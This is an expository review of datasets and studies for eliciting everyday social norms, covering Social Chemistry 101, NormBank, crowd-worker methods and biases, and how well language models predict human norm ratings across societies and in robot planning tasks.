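*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 62,000 are titles of posts on two Reddit forums where people confess things or ask whether they behaved badly. Another 30,000 are sentences from very short stories, and 12,000 are headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. Workers read a situation and wrote one to five "rules of thumb", each consisting of an action and a judgment of it, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am." They wrote 292,000 rules, averaging ten words each.

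The instructions included examples of rules to avoid.

| Instruction | Situation | Not acceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include a judgment and an action | Telling a husband not to buy his dream boat | "Boats are expensive" | "It's mean to squash someone's dreams" |
| Make sense without the situation | Anger at a sister who skipped their father's funeral because of his crimes | "It makes them feel bad" | Families may cut off a relative who commits serious crimes |
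| Stay relevant to the situation | Wanting to uninvite a friend from a wedding | "It's rude to point at people you don't know" | "It's devastating to be excluded from a wedding you were invited to" |
| Be neither too specific nor too vague | Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday | "Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude", or "It's rude to be cheap" | "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores" |

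Workers also had to explain the basics of good behavior as if to a five-year-old and to avoid restating or inverting a rule they had already written.

These instructions lead workers to write general rules. A worker who can't refer to the situation, is writing for a child and has to cover other cases will drop most of the details. For the situation "punching someone", Forbes and colleagues give the rule "It is unacceptable to injure a person." Taken literally, it forbids surgery and boxing. The rules are deliberately general so that they carry over to new situations, but a robot in a particular place needs the details.

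The situations also concern relationships more than places. Forbes and colleagues print nine of the 451 rules about smoking. One forbids smoking inside and another permits asking someone not to smoke in your car. Several are health advice, and none mentions a restaurant, a hospital or any other public setting.

### Labels based on one worker's guess

In a second task, workers split each rule into its action and its judgment and labeled it on 12 attributes. Four of these are close to the parts of a deontic statement.

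| Attribute | What the worker reports | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | How the rule judges the action, whether or not the worker agrees | Very bad, bad, expected/OK, good, very good |
| Agreement | The share of people who would probably agree | Under 1%, 5–25%, 50%, 75–90%, over 90% |
| Cultural pressure | The pressure that the worker or people they know feel | Five grades, from strongly against to strongly for |
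| Legality | Whether the action is legal where the worker lives | Illegal, depends or tolerated, legal |

Cultural pressure is the most useful of these for a norm survey because it comes closest to measuring how strongly people demand a behavior. It also helps separate prescriptions from permissions, which the judgment label combines in its middle answer. Wearing clothes in public and reading before bed might both be "expected/OK", but people face strong pressure only to wear clothes.

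The agreement label is less reliable. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, point out that most rules have labels from only one worker, so "75–90%" is usually one person's guess at how many people agree. They reanalyzed 400 rules, each labeled by 50 workers, and found that the workers' estimates matched one another no better than chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.032, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

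This figure needs checking, because with 50 ratings per rule the coefficient can't fall below −1/49, or about −0.02. Some ratings may have been missing from the calculation. The workers may also have produced a value near zero without answering at random, if they all thought that most people accept most of the rules and disagreed only about which rules have more support. Even then, a designer can't use the label to identify which rules are widely shared.

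The estimates also depended slightly on who made them. In Forbes and colleagues' own analysis of the 400 rules, women, city dwellers, more educated workers and those in Democratic-leaning states tended to assume more agreement. Of these characteristics, only politics was related to cultural pressure, and that effect was small.

### Models trained on the rules

Forbes and colleagues trained several language models, all now very old, to write rules for new situations. Human raters scored the best model's rules 2.77 for relevance on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.20 for rules drawn at random from the collection. The researchers also had the models write rules to match given labels. The table shows how well GPT-2 XL, the model that followed labels most consistently, matched four of them on a scale from 0 to 1.

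| Label | GPT-2 XL | Random rule |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Cultural pressure | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Agreement with the rule | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Legality | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The model learned something about judgment and pressure but nothing about agreement with the rule, as expected if the rule-agreement label is mostly noise. It did somewhat better than a random rule (0.38 against 0.28) on a separate label for agreement with the judgment of the action. The tie on legality is probably because most of the actions are legal.

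Later systems, including Delphi, were trained on Social Chemistry 101 and similar collections. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) report that Delphi labeled it inappropriate to yell, to breathe heavily or to ask people about their sex lives. But people yell on roller coasters, runners breathe heavily, and doctors ask such questions at routine checkups. Ziems and colleagues designed their own collection, *NormBank*, to capture contexts like these.

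### One act and the circumstances that change the verdict

Workers for NormBank get a setting and a behavior, such as a dentist's office and asking for a toothbrush. They describe when the behavior is expected (a duty, or very likely), when it is okay, and when it is unexpected (forbidden, or very unlikely).

Each condition, which Ziems and colleagues call a constraint, has four parts, such as "attribute, age bracket, is, child". Workers choose constraints from menus or type their own. A constraint can restrict the physical environment, a person's role or attributes, or what else the person is doing. The behavior gets the label if all the constraints in any one group hold. In the sample form, asking for a toothbrush is expected under one group for a child who is about to leave while a dental hygienist is present, and under another for someone who is brushing another person's teeth while a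 dental assistant is present.

Adding a constraint can reverse the verdict, as in an example about drinking soda.

| Constraints | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The person is a waiter | Okay |
| The person is working | Okay |
| The person is a waiter and is working | Not okay |

Neither fact matters alone, so a program that judged them separately and combined the results would wrongly conclude that the waiter may drink. Researchers who run vignette surveys call this an interaction. Another constraint, such as a manager's request that the waiter taste a new drink, could reverse the verdict again. Ziems and colleagues call such reasoning non-monotonic, meaning that a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion.

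The collection has about 155,000 norms with an average of 2.6 constraints each, in 129 settings.

### Whether the format combines listing with vignettes

The format only partly combines the main strength of free-listing, that respondents supply the content, with the main strength of vignettes, that the conditions are explicit.

NormBank's workers specify when a norm applies, but they don't name the norms. The settings come from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, and MovieGraphs, a collection of film scenes. GPT-3, an early language model, supplied the roles and the behaviors, about 113 per setting after the researchers removed errors and duplicates. If GPT-3 didn't propose pushing in one's chair at a library, workers couldn't say when people are supposed to do it. Workers did add conditions the researchers hadn't foreseen, and 31% of the constraints contain a value that wasn't in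 the menus. Their suggestions also led the researchers to add a category for restrictions such as formal or adults-only events.

In Social Chemistry 101, workers write the rules themselves, but only those that a Reddit post or a story brings to mind.

Neither collection has the main strength of a vignette survey, which is that the researcher can infer how people combine conditions. NormBank asks workers to describe this themselves, and their answers don't show how much each constraint matters or how many people would accept the rule. A researcher could recover some of this information by rewriting the entries as scenarios for other people to judge.

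Ziems and colleagues had evaluators check a sample of the entries. In 82.5% of them, all the constraints could be true at once. Evaluators rated 82% of individual constraints as relevant and said 73% expressed a social rule or expectation. By majority vote, they judged only 55% of the entries fully correct.

A designer who copied entries into a robot would therefore include many rules that most of these evaluators rejected. Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreements to people's different backgrounds. For example, one worker marked honoring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, and someone unfamiliar with the custom marked it as unexpected. In such cases the majority may be wrong. But differences in background are a poor explanation for the roughly one in six entries whose constraints contradict one another.

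A model trained on NormBank predicted the workers' labels for new pairs of setting and behavior with 75% accuracy. This figure measures agreement with the workers and doesn't show that the model's answers are correct. Training a model on NormBank beforehand raised its accuracy on a separate test of moral dilemmas from 64% to 71%, but raised its accuracy on judgments of real-life anecdotes only from 68.3% to 68.7%.

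### Exceptions that workers may have made up

Workers could mark a behavior as never or always expected, but the instructions asked them to try to think of creative constraints first. This helps find rare cases, but it also encourages workers to invent exceptions they have never encountered.

The menus also encourage workers to guess about unfamiliar groups, since they list 195 countries and all the workers lived in the United States. About 24% of the norms depend on attributes such as country, religion or social class. Two questions in the researchers' own qualifying test assume that Hinduism forbids shellfish, which is doubtful because many Hindus eat shrimp, though many others are vegetarians.

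Some constraints also add little information. In one entry, smoking a cigar in a limousine is okay if the smoker is an adult, no young children are present, nobody minds the smoke, and the limousine's rules don't forbid smoking. The last condition nearly restates the verdict. Researchers could ask workers to mark each exception as something they have seen, heard about or imagined, and then ask people who know the setting about the imagined ones.

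### Paying for each constraint

NormBank's workers earned a base rate plus a bonus for every constraint they added, and their median pay was $30 an hour. Ziems and colleagues intended the bonus to encourage expressive and creative answers, but it also rewards workers for adding unnecessary constraints, each of which narrows the rule. The entry about a child who is about to leave the dentist's doesn't cover an adult who asks for a toothbrush, though few people would mind the adult asking.

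The evaluators' ratings are consistent with this kind of padding. Workers averaged 2.7 constraints per entry, of which 82% were relevant. BART, a model trained on their entries, averaged 1.6, of which at least 94% were relevant. However, another model, T5, also averaged 2.7 in one setup, with 79% relevant and no payment involved. Longer entries may just have more room for mistakes. If each constraint independently has an 82% chance of being relevant, the chance that every constraint is relevant is 82% for a one-constraint entry and about 55% for a three-constraint entry (0.82³). Measuring the effect of the bonus would require a second group of workers paid a flat rate.

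Ziems and colleagues took several precautions against poor work:

- Workers had to answer at least five of six test questions correctly.
- In a trial round, they received 75 to 200 words of feedback on each submission, and moved on to the main task after three good ones.
- A program flagged workers whose answers hardly varied.
- The researchers checked 250 annotations in each of three random audits.

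Forbes and colleagues used a similar process, with a paid test, a trial round in which they reviewed every rule, and spot checks of each later batch. Such checks can catch careless or badly formed entries, but they can't establish that an exception exists when the reviewers have never encountered it either.

### Who writes the rules

Only 137 people worked on Social Chemistry 101, about one for every 2,100 rules, so the number of rules that mention a topic may reflect the habits of a few prolific workers. Of the 137, 89% were white, and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to English-speaking cultures in North America. Ziems and colleagues also acknowledge that their workers don't represent all cultures, and they released the workers' answers to questionnaires about politics and morality so that others can look for bias.

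Screening can narrow the pool further. For *EgoNormia* (2025), a test of how well models understand norms in physical situations, researchers screened 350 people and accepted 33%. Among other things, candidates had to identify the best actions and the reasons for them. This requirement removes careless people, but it may also remove careful people whose norms differ from the researchers'.

Some newer work starts with people from the communities concerned. For *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), researchers in 49 countries contributed norms from their own experience, and the team added others from existing collections. Three annotators with native-level knowledge of the culture reviewed each norm. Researchers are hardly typical members of a community, but they are much better placed than American crowd workers to say what is expected in Cambodia.

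The same benchmark also has a set of "universal" norms, and Social Chemistry 101 is one of its sources, so rules from 137 people in the United States could end up labeled universal. To guard against this, Liang and colleagues had three annotators with broad cross-cultural backgrounds review each candidate, and kept it only if at least two confirmed the label. Across both sets, 3,323 of 4,345 candidates passed. The check is useful but lenient, because the annotators were confirming a label already proposed. When two people relabeled 100 of the norms from scratch, they reached a kappa of 0.78, which is substantial agreement, but they still disagreed on about one norm in nine.

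## Whether language models can replace the respondents

The workers who wrote rules for Social Chemistry 101 and NormBank drew on everyday knowledge, much of which also appears in books, advice columns and online arguments. Language models learn from such text, so a researcher might get similar answers from a model without recruiting anyone. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* reports that several researchers call these models a "distilled form of crowdsourcing" because so many people contributed to the training data. A model can also rate every cell of a behavior–situation matrix, however large.

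### Predicting American ratings

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for replacing respondents with language models in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They took the 555 scenarios in the 2023 American survey, such as laughing at a job interview, and told a model to imagine that people from the United States had rated each one from 0 to 9 and to estimate the average rating. They asked about each scenario five times and averaged the answers.

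Strimling and colleagues measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between a set of ratings and the survey's average ratings, in either direction. Someone who rates three scenarios 7, 2 and 5 when the averages are 6, 4 and 5 has an error of (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1. They calculated this for every respondent and every model, and counted how many respondents had a larger error than each model.

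| Model | Mean absolute error | Respondents it beat | Respondents it beat after rounding to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because respondents could answer only in whole numbers.

The models still had a different task from the respondents, since they estimated the average rating while the respondents gave their own. If half of the respondents rate an act 3 and the other half rate it 7, a model that answers 5 has no error and every respondent has an error of 2, even though they all reported their views correctly. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is mostly a person's report of a shared standard. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday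 norms* (2026), the same team removed the difference by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too. Six models clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme estimates, as if each act were simply right or wrong.

A model can beat individual respondents and still be less accurate than a survey, which averages many people. The survey's median standard error of 0.32, with about 40 ratings per scenario, implies that individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, the average of n new respondents will differ from the published average by about 0.8 × 2 × √(1/n + 1/40). By this formula, six or seven respondents per scenario would match GPT-4.5's accuracy, and about four would match Claude Sonnet 4's. A second survey with 40 ratings per scenario would have an error of about 0.36, roughly half that of the best model.

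The survey's results may also have been online when the companies trained these models. GPT-4.5 probably wasn't repeating them, though, because some of its estimates were more than three points off.

### Errors that several models share

The table shows how far each model's estimate was above or below the survey average in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Survey average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
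|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | 1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 2.84 | 2.96 | 2.18 | 1.54 |

Only GPT-4.5 made a large error about waving, so a researcher who asked several models would notice it. The errors about mumbling and kissing at the movies are harder to catch because all four models erred in the same direction. Strimling and colleagues suggest that mumbling sounds bad in general but is the considerate way to talk during a film, and that fiction overrepresents kissing in cinemas. They also suggest that respondents asked about reading in church thought of hymns and scripture, while the models' estimates reflect reading as a solitary activity.

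Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged 0.49. Averaging the models therefore helps less than averaging people. If each model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.49, averaging four models reduces the standard deviation to √(0.49 + 0.51/4) = 0.79, and adding more models could never bring it below 0.70. Averaging four people with independent errors of the same size would reduce it to 0.5.

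The 2026 follow-up confirmed this pattern. Combining models helped little, combining people helped a great deal, and combining people with models worked best. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) found that crowds of people and models reduced bias in responses to news headlines, whereas averaging several models could make it worse.

### What the models miss across 90 societies

A model could do well in the American test by drawing on text that is mostly about people like the respondents. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested whether models do as well across the 90 societies in the Global Study of Everyday Norms. They asked GPT-5 to estimate the average rating of each of the 150 scenarios in each named society, and later repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1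 Pro.

The study scored compression and cross-cultural correlation separately. Compression is the spread of a model's estimates across societies divided by the spread of the survey averages. Despite the name, a low number means that the model makes the societies look too similar. Cross-cultural correlation measures whether the model gives higher estimates to the societies whose respondents gave higher ratings. In this invented example, respondents in four societies rate talking on a bus, and three models estimate each society's average rating.

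| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Society D | Compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | | |
| Model 1 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Model 1 has the order right but halves every difference, so a researcher who knew this could double them to recover the survey's differences. Model 2 gets the size of the differences right but puts them between the wrong societies. Model 3 has both faults. A robot that relied on Model 3 would chat to passengers in society A, where people disapprove, and keep quiet in society C, where they mildly approve.

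The real models were closest to Model 3. In the next table, the average error is on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and a negative bias means the model's estimates were stricter than the respondents' ratings.

| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural correlation | Average error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.87 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.93 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.68 | −0.19 |
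| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.85 | −0.44 |

Sampling noise in the survey explains only a little of this. After correcting for it, Eriksson and colleagues estimate compression at 0.47 to 0.54 and the correlations at 0.26 to 0.40.

The weak correlation is a more serious fault than the compression. Some compression is sensible, because a forecaster who is unsure how societies differ should keep the estimates close together. Dividing GPT-5's correlation by its compression gives 0.27/0.49 = 0.55, so a one-point gap between two societies in its estimates corresponds on average to a gap of only about half a point in the survey. This calculation is approximate because both figures are averages over scenarios, but it implies that doubling the gaps to undo the compression would make the estimates worse.

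Within a single society, the same models ranked the 150 scenarios well, with average correlations between 0.83 and 0.87. Since norms vary more between situations than between societies, a model can score well on Japan or Brazil by estimating that people everywhere disapprove of shouting at a funeral. A designer could therefore use a model to rank acts, but not to set the cutoff for a prohibition.

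### Kissing, local languages and the unnamed society

The models did better on some behaviors than on others. GPT-5's average cross-cultural correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models were more accurate for acts that respondents considered vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that this is because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity, but they treat the explanation as provisional because the study included only 15 behaviors.

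Asking the models in the local language helped modestly. In 16 societies, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation. But the added variation didn't always match the real differences. Algerian and Saudi respondents answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between the two societies, whether the question was in English or Arabic.

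When the question named no society, three of the models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States, and Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its own for Australia. These default estimates weren't especially close to the norms that Americans reported in the survey. A designer who asks a model whether people may eat in a library, without naming a society, will probably get something like the model's version of American norms.

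Errors were larger for less developed societies, although most of this pattern disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues accounted for how unusual and how varied each society's ratings were. UMass Amherst (2026) describes a paper with a similar result, in which GPT-4o, now an old model, was more accurate about the moral concerns of Western nations. Zewail, who co-wrote the paper, argues that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models.

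The models were also poor at estimating change. Eriksson and colleagues asked them what the ratings would have been twenty years earlier, and compared the implied changes with the changes in ratings between Gelfand's survey and the Global Study. Always guessing that an act had become more acceptable would have been right for 56% of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for 65%, and the others for 46% to 52%.

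Newer models may do better, but progress on this task hasn't been steady. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5 on all the measures in the table, though it ran without the reasoning step that GPT-5 used. In the American study, GPT-5 had a larger average error than GPT-4.5. Eriksson and colleagues used more recent models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to help write their paper but did not test them.

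### When nobody asks about the norm

A model may estimate a rating accurately when a researcher asks for it and still ignore the norm when it plans what a robot should do. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested planning in 550 simulated scenes. In each scene, the model receives a first-person image and an ordinary errand, such as collecting a toy from a pickup point where other people are waiting. The model can complete the errand by queuing or by cutting in. The score depends on its actions, so a plan that mentions politeness but then cuts in fails.

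GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned every scene three times, with three levels of guidance. The examples come from a task in which the robot has to reach a trash bin across the road.

| Guidance | What the instruction adds to the errand | Complied with the norm | Complied and completed the errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | Nothing | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Category cue | "Please follow traffic rules." | 43.9% | 34.5% |
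| Specific cue | A reminder to use the crosswalk | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Without a cue, the models completed the errand in 67.4% of trials, and in 779 of the 1,650 trials they did so while breaking the norm.

The jump from 24.7% to 63.8% resembles the gap between recall and recognition in people, who accept many norms that they don't think to list. The category cue works much like an interviewer's semantic prompt. But the other two conditions don't test memory. With no cue, nobody asks the model for norms, so its score is closer to an observation of conduct than to a free-list. The passengers in Milan who stayed seated until Batman boarded are a better human comparison than respondents who forgot a rule. The specific cue tells the model to follow the rule, so it measures whether the model obeys an instruction. To test recognition, a researcher would ask the model whether the rule applies in the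 scene.

The models never returned a mop or washed a used dish without a cue. When the instruction stated the rule, they returned the mop in 50.0% of trials and washed the dish in 42.7%. They may have failed without a cue because both duties arise after the errand is done, and a trial ends once the model decides that the task is complete.

Zhao and colleagues also tried other kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro. Adding the five NormBank entries that a search program ranked as most relevant raised compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. A written description of the relevant facts, such as that water is running from a faucet, raised it to 67.1%, close to the 70.4% reached with the rule itself. They conclude that failing to notice the relevant evidence is a bigger problem than lacking access to general norms. The comparison is imperfect because some of the descriptions hint at the answer, including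 one that tells the robot to consider whether it should enter a bedroom, and because nobody checked whether the NormBank entries were relevant.

Zhao and colleagues chose the benchmark's norms themselves and say that these norms aren't culturally universal. Even so, their results support collecting norms explicitly, because a robot is much more likely to follow a rule that its designer has written into the instructions than one the model has to supply itself.

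### Jobs that a model can do

A model can safely draft items for a survey, because respondents will judge the items afterward. GPT-3 did this for NormBank, and a newer model could suggest behaviors the researcher hadn't considered for a library survey. It may still miss norms that people rarely write about, so it is still worth collecting a few free-lists from visitors.

A language model can also provide provisional estimates where ratings are missing. For a new behavior in one of the 15 American situations, an error of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 9 matters little if the estimate is 1 or 8, but a lot if it is near a cutoff of 4.5. For Kuwait, the ratings for kissing and flirting are missing, and these are the two behaviors on which the models distinguish societies best. But a correlation of about 0.6 accounts for only 36% of the variation between societies, so a designer should treat these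 estimates as guesses and have the robot err on the side of caution.

A third use of language models is to flag odd survey answers. If the survey average for a scenario differs from a model's estimate by three points, the researcher can check for a mistranslation, careless respondents or an ambiguous label. The disagreement about reading in church would have led to a useful change, such as splitting the item into "read scripture" and "read a novel". The researcher shouldn't correct the survey to match the model. For mumbling at the movies, that would replace a sound average with an error that four models share.

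### Where the answers have to come from people

These studies score the models against national averages for common acts in familiar places. None tests a single hospital, a small religious community or a particular office. Two wards in one hospital can have opposite norms about interruptions, as the delivery robot case showed, and a model can reflect that difference only if someone has written about it or the designer describes it in the prompt. A designer could supply the ward's manual, but the manual would leave out the tacit norms.

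The models would probably do worse in settings that people seldom describe. If Eriksson and colleagues are right that the estimates for kissing are better because people discuss it explicitly, the customs of a village funeral or a night shift should be among the hardest to estimate. Researchers haven't shown this directly, and readers can't tell from a model's fluent answer that it rests on little text.

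Models may be able to estimate both people's average answer and how much they disagree. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple prompting strategies make models better at reproducing the full spread of people's answers and less sensitive to wording. One of its two datasets is a U.S.-representative set of 144 moral scenarios. If the result extends to everyday settings, a model could help distinguish a mild consensus from a split, at least among Americans. A designer would still need to ask the people in a particular setting who objects to a rule there and why.

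The participatory designers' objection applies even to accurate models. Residents of a care home may want to change a norm that a model predicts correctly, and they can't do so if nobody consults them.
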